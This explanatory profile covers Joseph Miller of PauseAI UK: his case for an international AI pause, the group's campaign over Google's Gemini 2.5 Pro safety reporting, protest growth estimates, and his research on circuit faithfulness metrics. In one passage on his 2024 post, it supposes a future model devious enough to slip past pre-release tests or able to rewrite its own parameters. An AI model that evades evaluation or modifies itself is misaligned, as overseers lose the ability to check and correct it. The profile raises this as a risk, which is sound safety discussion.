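# Joseph Miller: PauseAI UK organising and interpretability research

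## Who is Joseph Miller, and why does he want AI development paused?

Joseph Miller is an AI safety researcher and the director of PauseAI UK, the British organisation in a campaign network that wants governments to halt work on the most capable AI systems until developers can build them safely. AI safety is the study of how to keep AI from doing serious harm, including harm from people losing control of a system more capable than they are. Miller studies what goes on inside neural networks, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He also organises protests and lobbies Members of Parliament.

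Miller studied mathematics and worked as a software engineer. In 2021 he built one of the earliest text-to-image websites, which PauseAI UK says gained over a million users in less than six months. He then moved into AI safety research, as a research engineer at the non-profit FAR.AI and as a fellow of MATS, a programme that pairs newer researchers with experienced mentors. At FAR.AI he co-wrote *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), which describes how the team beat KataGo, a program far stronger than human Go players, by getting it to blunder rather than by playing better Go.

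Miller's campaigning began in May 2023, when he joined a protest that Alistair Stewart had organised outside Google DeepMind's London office. There were "just the two of us", Miller recalls in an interview with Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*. He went on to run the British group largely by himself, and from about mid-2025 he gave it most of his time, as he writes in *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026). He was still its director in September 2026. His position at Oxford University is less clear. According to a biographical note to an essay he wrote in January 2026, he would start a doctorate there in autumn 2026. But PauseAI UK's fundraising page from the same year describes him as already pursuing it, and OxTalks, the university's events listing, gave Oxford as his affiliation in November 2025.

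### The pause and the machines it would cover

PauseAI wants an international agreement to stop developing general-purpose AI beyond the most capable current models. Development of narrow systems, such as those for medical diagnosis, could continue. In Miller's version, set out in *One year of PauseAI UK*, an international AI Safety Agency would decide when developers could safely build more capable systems. Any sufficiently large group of countries could veto the deployment of a superhuman system, which would give bargaining power to countries that fear exclusion from the benefits. Enforcement would rely on the supply chain for AI chips. Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised processors that only a handful of companies can make, so governments could in principle track where they go. Miller leaves treaty drafting to other groups, such as the Machine Intelligence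 Research Institute in California. PauseAI US operates independently.

A neural network is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A computer sets these during training by running the network on many examples and repeatedly adjusting each parameter slightly to improve the output. When the trained network handles an input, it computes more numbers, called activations, on the way to its answer. An engineer can read every parameter and activation and still not know why the model answered as it did, because none of the numbers is labelled. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out from those numbers what procedure the network is carrying out. In the survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Sharkey, Chughtai and 27 co-authors, including Miller, express the hope that progress will give people more assurance about how AI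 systems behave. Miller's main papers are about how researchers test explanations of what a network is doing and, with co-authors, gradient routing, a way to control which parts of a network learn from which data.

### "Why I'm doing PauseAI"

In spring 2024, Miller published his case for protest, "Why I'm doing PauseAI", on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. The post begins with GPT-5, the model he thought OpenAI was then starting to train.

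Miller thought GPT-5 was very unlikely to end the world, but more likely to kill him than an asteroid, a supervolcano, a plane crash or a brain tumour. It bothered him how little anyone could know beforehand. Developers can forecast a new model's cross-entropy loss, a score for how well it predicts the next piece of text, but they can't predict from it which abilities the model will have. He saw a small but real chance that GPT-4 was already quite close to a superhuman system, or that GPT-5 would be so good at interpretability that it could rewrite its own parameters and improve itself. Tests might catch a dangerous model before its wide release, but he also saw a small chance that the model would be devious enough to get past them, or that it would already be too late once training had finished. He considered it a failure that humanity was taking such gambles at all.

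Miller wrote that most AI governance work had modest goals and that few people were directly trying to prevent GPT-6. He hoped that alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, would produce more robust solutions in time, but few alignment researchers expected that.

Miller later acknowledged problems with two of his supporting claims. He had written that OpenAI feared governance so little that it had told the British government it would not give it GPT-5 for testing before release. On 17 May 2024 he added a note saying he now thought this was probably false. He had also written that OpenAI's safety researchers were leaving rapidly. When a reader objected that his links covered only two people, Miller granted that the wording was slightly hyperbolic and counted five departures in under six months. The first correction removes his most concrete example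 of a company disregarding a government, but his larger point, that nobody had a plan for stopping GPT-6, does not depend on it.

Miller's "Plan B" was therefore mass protest. Protesters don't need a new idea, as alignment researchers do, or somebody's permission, as policy advisers do, and they can copy methods that earlier movements wrote down in detail. Miller also thought that PauseAI's demand required unusually little sacrifice. Climate protesters ask people to rebuild the energy system, while PauseAI asks them to do without a technology that doesn't exist yet and that almost nobody outside the industry and government cares deeply about. He admitted that people might be forgoing large benefits, but he doubted that many would be upset about it.

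Miller's model was the American sugar lobby. The post quotes a US politician who made a rude joke to a sugar lobbyist and then got phone calls for five weeks. The callers made pumps, plugs or boxes for sugar production, or were mayors of towns with a sugar employer. "We need to become the Sugar Lobby," Miller wrote. The story is a good illustration of how an organised minority can put pressure on an elected official. But the callers were defending their own livelihoods, and the people with that kind of stake in AI mostly want development to continue. Miller partly concedes this when he calls policy-makers and chief executives highly motivated to let it continue. PauseAI needs the same persistence from people who are trying to prevent a disaster that hasn't happened.

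Miller's last argument is about timing. When ChatGPT made the public notice AI, the people who worried about alignment were not ready to use the moment. Miller expected another such moment when people realised that AI was coming for their jobs, and he wanted an organisation to exist by then because people react too late to exponential growth. He said in the comments that the main purpose of the protests at that stage was to build momentum for later. His argument can't be properly tested until that moment comes, so low turnout in 2024 is no evidence against it, and nothing that happened that year could have been much evidence for it.

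### How much risk is acceptable?

One commenter asked how low the risk would have to be for him to be happy to unpause. Miller said about a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction for each new GPT. He guessed that the risk from GPT-5 was roughly the same, so he would have accepted releasing that model and then pausing.

Miller reached the figure of 1 in 10,000 by weighing AI against other dangers. He used estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from an engineered pandemic, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. If AI could reduce the other risks, some extra risk from AI might be justified. Miller would have set the figure higher given a concrete plan for using AI against pandemics, but he thought AI progress would probably increase that danger before reducing it. He was also "very bullish" about what a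 safe, highly capable AI could do, and said curing ageing would be worth some risk.

Another reader found the threshold "wild". There are about 8 billion people, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all of them comes to

8,000,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 800,000 deaths in expectation,

before anyone counts future generations. The direct answer to this came from a third commenter, not from Miller: any choice that trades one risk to all of humanity against another will involve enormous numbers of lives, and trading such risks was what Miller had said he was doing. That seems right to me­thodological critics and supporters alike only if the other side of the ledger is filled in, and Miller never estimated how many expected deaths a new GPT would prevent.

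Another commenter argued that 800,000 was far too low, because a model that could kill everyone could also kill many millions without killing everyone. The commenter used the statistical pattern of war deaths to estimate 67.6 million expected deaths per model. The general point is fair, but the estimate isn't usable, because the distribution behind it has a minimum of about 25 million deaths, which would mean a catastrophe every time a company releases a model.

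Miller's later statements sound much starker. In November 2025 he gave a talk in Oxford titled "Why AI Will Cause Human Extinction". In his January 2026 essay for a study of human resilience in the AI age, Miller (2026) cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,000 AI researchers whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5 per cent, and writes that we must not accept this level of risk. At a protest outside Downing Street in September 2026, he told Foot, "If we don't pause, 10 per cent is somewhat optimistic."

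The 10 per cent figure probably came from that month's news. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Foot gives the period as "by the end of the decade", which is much shorter, and it isn't clear which period Miller meant. He went on to say he doesn't expect extinction, because he thinks people will realise how dangerous this is and stop. So the title of the Oxford talk is best read as a warning about continuing without a pause.

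Miller did not necessarily change his mind between 2024 and 2026. The 1 in 10,000 was his guess for a single model and his limit for any single model, while the 10 per cent covers every model that companies will build over a period of years if nobody stops them. The two figures are still far apart. At 1 in 10,000 each, it would take more than a thousand releases to reach a 10 per cent chance of extinction. If ten more generations of models carry that 10 per cent between them, each carries about 1 per cent, a hundred times his limit. Such a rise would fit the 2024 post, where his worry was always GPT-6 and its successors. But Miller did not make this calculation in the essay or the interview, and in neither did he return to his old threshold or say what evidence had moved him. The September remark was a judgement he gave to a reporter at a protest, and it shouldn't be treated as a worked-out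 forecast.

Miller comes closest to connecting his research with his campaigning in the January essay. He writes that AI systems are not programs in the traditional sense but networks with hundreds of billions of parameters, and that people discover their behaviour afterwards, "often by accident, often too late". His example is a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after months of conversation with a chatbot that no one had intended to be harmful. He asks what hope there is of controlling something more capable than any human if companies failed to prevent this despite having every incentive to. The example shows that present methods are unreliable, but not that this would lead to a loss of control in a stronger system. For that claim he relies on the warnings of senior scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and he cites none of his own papers. In 2024 he had listed a model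 that was too good at interpretability among the ways things could go wrong, though one might expect an interpretability researcher to argue that his field could solve the problem.

### Can a mass movement stay accurate?

The longest dispute under the 2024 post was with a commenter named Rudolf, whose objection Miller called probably the best argument against PauseAI. It started when another reader suggested that people could support the movement now and drop it later if conditions changed. Rudolf doubted this because movements have inertia, and a person who helps to start one may not be able to stop it. He also argued that a movement's methods determine who joins, and that those people then choose its next methods.

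Rudolf's test case was environmentalism. The science was fairly straightforward, the cause was necessary, and the movement achieved a lot, including a huge shift in public opinion. But it also spent enormous effort opposing nuclear power and genetically modified crops, which Rudolf thought harmed its own goals. He blamed this on careless thinking, and was unsure whether the movement had done more good than harm overall. He suggested that protest works best against simple and widespread political oppression, and that complex technical questions are better left to sober specialists inside institutions, like the RAND think tank's staff who worked on nuclear strategy.

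Miller replied that Rudolf was comparing a risky path with an imaginary safe one, and that the default of letting companies go on gambling was worse. He countered the example of environmentalism with the abolitionists, the suffragettes, the civil rights movement, Gay Pride and Britain's then-recent ban on the American XL Bully, a type of dog. He thought AI was easier to understand than climate change, since people only need to grasp that creating something smarter than yourself is dangerous. He also argued that governments had failed to act on careful arguments for pandemic preparedness made long before Covid, and that an emotional and even sloppy mass movement would probably have helped.

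The pandemic is his strongest example, because it is a technical problem on which experts tried persuasion and failed. His list of movements is weaker support. Apart from the dogs, every case on it is a fight against the kind of plain injustice where Rudolf had already agreed that protest works.

Miller's other safeguard is PauseAI's name. He argued that because the name states the policy, the group's goal is harder to distort than something like "environmental justice". He repeats the point two years later in *One year of PauseAI UK*, where he also accepts that a movement whose members only partly understand the worst risks needs caution and constant attention to its message. He applied the same thinking when PauseAI UK marched with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with AI's present harms, by keeping a separate sign-up page and separate demands, as he explained beforehand. The name probably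 does protect the goal from being watered down, but it doesn't specify when a pause should end. Miller's own answer in 2024 was a probability of 1 in 10,000, and people who joined because of lost jobs would have no particular reason to stop protesting when an agency announced that the probability had fallen that low.

He was less certain about this than his replies to Rudolf suggest. When a different commenter wanted protesters to have reasonable demands and leave out jobs and copyright, he replied that anyone with that standard will only ever attend small protests. But he also raised the counterargument that a big movement that doesn't understand the problem will eventually diverge from its real objective, perhaps catastrophically. He didn't "really buy" it, because a pause is a large and stable target that suits most people's worries, but he said he was quite uncertain and asked for the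 commenter's opinion.

### Too early, or too easy to evade?

The same commenter thought a pause would probably do more good after AI had begun to speed up its own development than before. The usual reasoning is that researchers learn most about dangerous systems from systems that are nearly dangerous, so a year of delay improves safety more near the end than at the start. He added that the level of risk matters less than how much a pause would lower it. Miller's reply discussed protest but not timing. His post gives a partial answer, which is that political pressure takes years to build and has to start before it is needed. This is a reason to organise early, but someone could accept it and still want the pause itself to come later. Miller's position in 2024 was not far from this view, since he was willing to see GPT-5 released before a pause.

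Others doubted that a pause would work. One commenter, who feared independent researchers more than large companies, expected somebody to find a far cheaper way to train powerful AI. The big laboratories' systems would then be the only defence, so a pause would restrain the wrong people. Another reader answered that GPT-4 had cost about $100 million to train, so a hobbyist would need methods a thousand to ten thousand times more efficient. According to a later comment, developers were getting more of their gains from letting finished models compute for longer on each question, which limits on training runs don't restrict. Control over chips would restrict some of this computing too, but only if the agreement covered how people use chips they already own.

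British ministers object that a pause would benefit rival countries. Liz Kendall, as technology secretary, said in 2026 that it would leave "this powerful technology to be exploited by other nations". PauseAI UK responds in PauseAI's *UK Technology Secretary overlooks risks posed by AI* that it does not want a unilateral halt. Miller said there that no serious advocate was asking Britain to shut down its AI industry alone, and that he expected Britain, which hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, to lead the way to an international agreement.

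This answers Kendall's point as she put it, since a treaty that binds everyone gives no one an advantage. The remaining difficulty is whether the United States and China would sign. Miller argues in *One year of PauseAI UK* that until someone knows how to make superhuman AI safe, every major power has an interest in enforcing a pause, because none of them gains from a system it can't control. That follows if their governments share his estimate of the danger. A government that believes the risk is 1 in 10,000 and the prize is world leadership would see a reason to keep going, and Britain has limited means of persuading it otherwise.

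## What has PauseAI UK done, and what has come of it?

In its most prominent campaign, in 2025, PauseAI UK tried to get Google to keep a promise the company had already signed. This was a much smaller demand than a treaty.

### Google's promise and the missing safety report

Google and other AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The commitments are voluntary, and no country enforces them. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* quotes the first and eighth commitments. Under the first, companies assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate". Under the eighth, they explain how, "if at all", external actors such as governments and academics are involved in assessing the risks of their models.

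Because the eighth commitment includes the words "if at all", a company that lets no outsider test its model can keep the commitment by saying so, but breaks it by refusing to say. Nolan and Kahn (2025) explain in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that there is also an exception for public reporting. Companies may withhold details that would increase risk or expose commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, but they should still give them to their home government. Google's home government is that of the United States, so the company didn't owe the British government a confidential briefing.

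Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro free to the public on 25 March 2025 and described it as its most capable model yet. It did not publish a model card, which explains how a developer built and tested a model. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune magazine that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was coming. The next day Gemini's head of product told the news site TechCrunch that there was no card because the release was "experimental". Google didn't answer when Fortune asked whether the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, had examined this one.

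The card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It was six pages long, and Google said nothing in it about external testing. On 28 April Google added a mention of "third party external testers" but did not name them. According to PauseAI, Google also didn't name them in the technical reports it had published by June.

PauseAI concluded that Google had violated the spirit of the first commitment and explicitly violated the eighth. The charge about the eighth is strong, because a reporter had asked Google a direct question that it could have answered in one sentence. The charge about the first is weaker, because Google said it had done its own tests before release, and the commitment leaves the use of outside results to the company's judgement.

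PauseAI initially misstated Google's commitment. In its first invitation to a protest about the release, PauseAI said that Google had pledged to test its models "with independent third-party evaluators before release". In a later version, PauseAI said only that Google would consider such evaluators' results "as appropriate", which matches the commitment. Under the first wording, any release without outside testing would have been a breach. Rudolf, Miller's critic in 2024, had worried about mass movements being careless with technical detail. This was a small example, though the organisers did correct the text.

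### The mock trial and the letter

At the protest on 30 June 2025, campaigners staged a mock trial of Google DeepMind outside its London office. The event page lists Miller as host, but Loubser names Ella Hughes as the organiser in *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*, so credit for organising it should go at least partly to Hughes. Miller was also one of the spokespeople, and told Loubser that politicians "can't plead ignorance any more".

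On 29 August PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, after volunteers had emailed their MPs asking them to sign. Press reports that day put the number of politicians who signed at 60. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63, the number Miller now uses. Only 14 are MPs, out of 650 in the House of Commons. 22 sit in the House of Lords, including two bishops and the former defence secretary Des Browne, and 27 belong to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They come from more than ten parties, which is impressive for a group this small. But the letter is about testing and disclosure and doesn't mention a pause, so the signatures can't be counted as support for one.

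The signatories demanded that Google count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timeline for future safety reports, and state for every release which governments and outside groups had tested it and when.

Google rejected the accusation. A spokesperson told Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, that the company was fulfilling its commitments and that AISI and other testers check its models, adding that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". Google told TIME magazine that its outside testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that it had shared the model with AISI only after the release on 25 March. The statement to Nolan was therefore true but left out the timing, which was a large part of the signatories' complaint.

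Nolan notes that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's, and that OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it wasn't a frontier model. But Google was the natural target for a British group because DeepMind's headquarters are in London.

### Did the letter change what Google does?

In *One year of PauseAI UK*, Miller suggests that the letter might have led Google to give AISI pre-deployment access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. He writes that Google "notably" did so a couple of months after the letter, but he doesn't say outright that the letter was the cause.

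The sequence fits that explanation, but a simpler one is that Google returned to its normal practice. Nolan and Kahn reported in April 2025 that Google had given AISI earlier generations of Gemini to evaluate. Google may have lapsed with Gemini 2.5 Pro, perhaps because it was in a hurry, and may have been going to resume access with Gemini 3 Pro anyway. Reporters and AI policy experts had also been criticising Google since the spring. The signatories had asked Google to say who tested its models and when, not to provide pre-deployment access. A statement from Google or AISI about why the access resumed would help to settle the question, as would checking whether Google now reports its testers promptly for every release.

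The evidence is better for a more modest effect. In April Google would not say whether AISI had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. In August, when TIME was preparing its story on the letter, Google said it had shared the model with AISI after releasing it. PauseAI UK's letter, signed by 60 politicians, gave a journalist a reason to ask again, and the public learned what Google had withheld for five months. For that one model, this partly met the third demand. Miller doesn't report any progress on the other two.

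### Work in Parliament

In October 2025, PauseAI UK used the contacts it had made through the letter to hold a screening in Parliament of a documentary about SB-1047, a proposed AI safety law in California. Miller first said the event had helped to inform MPs and peers. When the film's director, Michaël Trazzi, asked in the comments how many had come, Miller replied that he believed it was two MPs and one member of the Lords, plus four or five parliamentary staff.

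PauseAI UK's bigger achievement was a debate on AI safety that December in Westminster Hall, a second chamber where MPs discuss subjects without voting on legislation. The group proposed the debate, helped to organise it, sent a memo to every MP beforehand and drafted some of the speeches. Miller believes that the MPs Ben Lake, Iqbal Mohamed and Shockat Adam used its notes. Lake and Mohamed had signed the letter to Hassabis.

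The group then proposed amendments to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was going through Parliament. One would create a way to notify AISI of cyberattacks that use AI in novel ways. Miller says that Mohamed tabled one of the group's amendments, that Lake did not, and that PauseAI UK had just asked several other MPs to co-sign. Tabling an amendment only puts it forward for consideration, and it is unclear whether this one got any further. Mohamed also asked for the group's input when he was chosen to put oral questions in Parliament.

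In Parliament, PauseAI UK has one friendly MP, a few others who answer its emails, and no known change to the law. That isn't bad for a group with a handful of organisers in its first year of serious lobbying, but it is far less pressure than the sugar lobby applies, which Miller took as his model in 2024. PauseAI UK has since begun campaigning for an AI Liability Bill, which would make developers answerable for harm their systems cause. Miller considers this the most useful law Britain could realistically pass soon.

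PauseAI UK ran two training conferences on behalf of PauseAI Global, the network's central body. The first brought about 60 volunteers to London in June 2025. The second, in Brussels in February 2026, ended with a public event in the European Parliament. Speakers included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Brando Benifei, one of the main architects of the EU's AI Act.

### The marches of 2026

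Until about spring 2025, no PauseAI UK protest had drawn as many as 50 people. Organisers expected more than 100 at the mock trial in June. Trazzi puts the turnout nearer 75, while Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* gives "just a few dozen". Some attendees had travelled a long way, including a man from Philadelphia, and the training conference was in London that month.

On 28 February 2026 PauseAI UK marched through King's Cross with Pull the Plug, a group founded in late 2025 by Harry Atkinson, who used to work in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Miller and his deputy, Matilda da Rui, hosted PauseAI's event page. The marchers went from OpenAI's office to those of Meta and Google. According to PauseAI's press release (2026), they wanted the heads of AI companies to back a pause publicly, as Hassabis had already done in principle.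 PauseAI counted more than 300 people. Pull the Plug said 500, but Transformer explains that this covered the whole day, including a discussion assembly afterwards, and that attendance peaked at about 300.

The main argument for marching together is that it reaches more people. Lurken told Transformer that people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms needed each other to have an impact. The joint march evidently drew people beyond the usual followers of AI policy. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was all over the news that week, but the marchers whom Transformer's reporter asked about it had not been following it.

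The drawback is that the crowd didn't agree on what it was protesting about. Many marchers talked about data centres and water. Illustrators objected to companies copying their work, and one speaker talked mainly about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Some committed supporters of a pause found this awkward. In *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, philh (2026) reports mixed feelings about the event. philh expects superintelligence to kill everyone and wants the companies to stop, but is otherwise optimistic about AI and calls the worry over water "dumb". The groups also want different solutions. Pull the Plug wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops, and an assembly could decide against a pause.

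By the end of 2026 the two groups were holding their big events separately. Pull the Plug organised a march to Downing Street on 5 December with Extinction Rebellion, reusing the February march's name, "March Against the Machines". The invitation, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, covers misinformation, surveillance, copyright and the environment, but not extinction or a pause. February's alliance looks more like cooperation on one event than a merger of two movements, though this doesn't prove that the groups fell out.

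PauseAI UK drew the most attention in September 2026, after news of AI agents hacking companies and a warning from an Anthropic researcher about extinction. The group protested outside Downing Street, on a Tuesday according to Foot and on Wednesday 16 September according to IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026). Neither report gives a crowd size, but Foot reports that tens of thousands of people had signed up to the campaign within days. Miller had expected most people to join because of AI progress. He thinks each person needs a certain amount of evidence before becoming concerned, that these thresholds follow a bell curve, and that more people pass theirs as AI improves. The September sign-ups are the best evidence so far that he was right.

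The next large event was a rally on 21 November. Mills (2026) reports in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* that around 1,000 people attended and that PauseAI described it as its largest to date. Mills doesn't give the city or say which national branch organised it, and the attendance figure is provisional. If it was a British rally and most of the sign-ups were British, at most about one in twenty new supporters attended.

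### How fast are the protests growing?

Miller wrote in *One year of PauseAI UK* that attendance had been doubling roughly every seven months. The calculation is simple. If a crowd grows from N₁ to N₂ over t months, then

doubling time = t / log₂(N₂/N₁).

Trazzi put the early protests, in November 2023 and May 2024, at about 20 people each. Growth from 20 people in November 2023 to 300 in February 2026 is a fifteenfold increase, or 3.91 doublings, in 27 months. That gives a doubling time of 27 / 3.91 = 6.9 months, which reproduces Miller's figure, but other reasonable choices give quite different answers.

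| Start | End | Months | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, November 2023 | 300, February 2026 (everyone) | 27 | 6.9 |
| 20, November 2023 | 150, February 2026 (PauseAI's half) | 27 | 9.3 |
| 75, June 2025 | 300, February 2026 (everyone) | 8 | 4.0 |
| 75, June 2025 | 150, February 2026 (PauseAI's half) | 8 | 8.0 |
| 300, February 2026 | 1,000, November 2026 (if comparable) | 8.7 | 5.0 |

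The biggest problem with the attendance trend is that the march was held jointly with another group. Miller had written that the two groups were there in equal numbers, so Trazzi argued that only about 150 people had come to demand a pause. Miller replied that 150 was a bit low, since many people had come for both causes and PauseAI had more sign-ups, but he accepted that counting all 300 might overstate the trend. He also called the count highly uncertain, because there was nowhere to see the whole crowd at once.

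The other problem is that turnout probably reflects organising effort as well as public concern. Turnout didn't grow between November 2023 and May 2024, and it dipped in February 2025. Miller said the dip came because he had been busy, and that attendance always depends strongly on how much work goes into organising. That is believable, but it means some of the later growth probably came from Miller working on the group nearly full time and gaining a deputy. Organisers can't keep doubling their effort every seven months. Miller eventually said he hadn't meant seven months as a precise figure, only that protests were getting bigger and the growth was accelerating, which the counts support.

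### Ten thousand volunteers or a million marchers

Miller describes two ways this growth might lead to a pause. In one, PauseAI UK becomes a lobby with 10,000 dedicated volunteers, including 20 in every MP's constituency who are ready to write to their MP and arrive together at meetings. (Twenty in each of the 650 constituencies would take 13,000.) The volunteers would press for an AI bill and, after a serious AI incident, protest every day until the prime minister agreed to negotiate.

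In spring 2026 the group had about 20 volunteers who gave more than three hours a month to behind-the-scenes work, and perhaps 100 who would fairly reliably turn up when asked. At one doubling every seven months, growing from 100 to 10,000 would take between six and seven doublings, or almost four years. Starting from 20 would take nine doublings, or more than five years. Miller gave himself about a 20 per cent chance of reaching 10,000 before transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, and about 50 per cent if he had ten staff. However, he set a fairly low bar for "dedicated", counting anyone who gives five hours a month, including time at protests.

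In the other scenario, protests keep doubling until an AI disaster, serious but short of extinction, frightens millions of people. PauseAI UK then calls a march in Westminster, a million people come, and the prime minister commits to opening negotiations for a global pause.

Trazzi, who thinks Miller is among the most competent people in the field and wants the group to get funding, tried to put a number on this. Continued doubling would produce protests of only about 10,000 people by early 2029, he calculated, so the disaster would have to multiply the crowd by another hundred. He gave the doubling trend a 0.5 chance of continuing, a sufficiently large disaster 0.1, and a government response to the protest 0.1:

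0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 0.5 per cent.

Miller objected that the last two factors are not independent, because a government is much more likely to act after a disaster than before one. The last number should therefore be the chance that the government acts given that the disaster and the huge march have happened, which Miller thought was "fairly high". He put the chance of a disaster at 0.3 but didn't give a figure for the government's response. If it were 0.5, the total would be 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 7.5 per cent, fifteen times Trazzi's estimate. Miller is right about the structure of the calculation, but the result depends almost entirely on two guesses about events with no close precedent.

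Trazzi also objected that after a disaster on that scale there might be an enormous march whether or not PauseAI UK existed, and that a British prime minister might have little influence over a treaty. Better probability estimates would not resolve these objections. Miller's evidence that his group matters is that London has had the world's largest AI protests since 2023, though he admitted there are "a million confounders". London also has Google DeepMind and hundreds of AI safety researchers. He added that donors should ask the narrower question of how much their money would increase the size of the protests.

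When Miller wrote, PauseAI UK cost about £100,000 a year for all its staff and activities, and PauseAI Global had paid for everything. The network was moving towards having national groups raise their own money, and Global could fund the British group only until the end of June 2026. Miller said the group had no money beyond that date, but it was still campaigning in September.

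## Can researchers trust their explanations of how a language model does a task?

Miller researches how to check claims about what a language model is doing inside. Mechanistic interpretability researchers often pick out a small part of a network and argue that it performs a particular task. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders found that small, reasonable changes to the usual test of such claims could turn a good result into a bad one. Miller, the first author, was at FAR.AI, and Chughtai and Saunders were independent researchers.

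### Components, connections and circuits

Most language models, including OpenAI's early model GPT-2, are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each one. Two kinds of component update these lists. An attention head moves information between tokens, for example from a name early in a sentence to the last word. An MLP layer, a small neural network of a simpler kind, transforms each token's list separately. Every component takes its input from the lists and adds its output back to them, as Li and Subramani (2026) explain in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, so any component can affect any later one.

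Researchers can therefore draw the model as a diagram whose nodes are the components, with a connection, or edge, from each component to every later one. A circuit is a part of this diagram thought to be responsible for one task.

The best-studied circuit is for completing sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out by hand which attention heads in GPT-2 do this. To test their answer, they kept the circuit and ablated the other heads, meaning they overwrote those heads' activations with values that carry no information about the names. If the circuit does the task, the model should still favour "Mary" over "John" about as strongly as before.

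A transformer gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness as the share of the gap between the two names' logits that survives the ablation:

logit difference recovered = (F_correct − F_incorrect) / (M_correct − M_incorrect) × 100%

M is the whole model, and F is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated. At 100%, the circuit favours the right name as strongly as the whole model does. Above 100%, it favours the right name more strongly, and below 0%, it favours the wrong one.

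### Six choices behind one percentage

Miller and colleagues list six choices that a researcher has to make before this formula gives a number.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Granularity: how finely to divide the model | Whole layers, heads and MLP layers, single neurons, or still smaller features |
| Component: what to overwrite | Nodes, edges, or complete paths from input to output |
| Replacement value | Zeros, random noise, an average over many prompts, or the value from one other prompt |
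| Token positions | Every position, or only those where the circuit is not supposed to act |
| Direction | Damage a run on a normal prompt, or repair a run on an altered one |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

Overwriting the output of a node, such as an attention head, changes what every later component receives, whereas overwriting one edge changes the input to only one component and so has fewer side effects. Paths are more precise still, but their number grows exponentially with the number of layers, so testing them all is often impractical.

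Replacing activations with zeros is simplest, but zero is not inherently a neutral value, and it can push the model into a state it never reaches in normal use. Averages, or values swapped in from other prompts, keep the model closer to normal. For the indirect object task, these come from altered prompts with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". They preserve whatever is the same in all the prompts, including the fact that a name should come next, and remove only the information about which name it should be.

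Which components a researcher changes depends on the direction of the test. A researcher can run the normal prompt and ablate everything outside the circuit, or run the altered prompt and restore the circuit's normal activations. Both tests compare the result with the whole model's, but the second isolates the circuit less well because the restored signal can also travel through connections outside it.

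Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that each differed from all the others in at least one of the six choices. Researchers therefore can't directly compare a faithfulness score from one study with a score from another.

### Retesting the indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues overwrote nodes with averages at specific token positions and got a score of 87%. Miller and colleagues changed these settings one at a time and in combination. Overwriting edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. Using swapped-in values instead of averages lowered it, but the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Overwriting at every token position also lowered the score. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below zero.

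The result for edges at specific positions is the most worrying, because Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in those terms. Its median score was well over 100%. This is not better than 100%, because it means that the parts left out were, on balance, weakening the model's preference for the right name, so the circuit is missing something that the model does.

Even the order of the arithmetic matters. Suppose there are two prompts. On the first, the whole model's logit difference is 4 and the circuit's is 3. On the second, the whole model's is 1 and the circuit's is 2. (These numbers are invented.) Averaging first, as Wang and colleagues did, gives

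((3 + 2) / 2) / ((4 + 1) / 2) = 2.5 / 2.5 = 100%.

Working out each prompt's percentage and then averaging gives

(75% + 200%) / 2 = 137.5%.

The first method makes the circuit look perfect, although the circuit matches the model on neither prompt. Miller and colleagues found the same pattern in the real data, where averaging the percentages gave substantially higher scores.

The results also varied widely between prompts. The middle half of the scores was spread over as much as 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent. These extreme values probably matter less than the spread in the middle, because the percentage becomes huge whenever the whole model barely prefers either name and the formula divides by a number close to zero. The spread in the middle means that the circuit reproduces the model on average partly because it overshoots on some prompts and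 falls short on others.

Word order was one source of variation. The circuit did better on prompts that name the eventual answer second, as in "John and Mary" where the answer is Mary, than on those that name it first. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) finds a similar gap with circuits that an algorithm picked out. A GPT-2 circuit found on answer-first prompts scored −0.12 on those prompts and 0.20 on answer-second ones, where 1 would match the whole model. Those circuits were poor overall, so this is weak support for an effect of word order.

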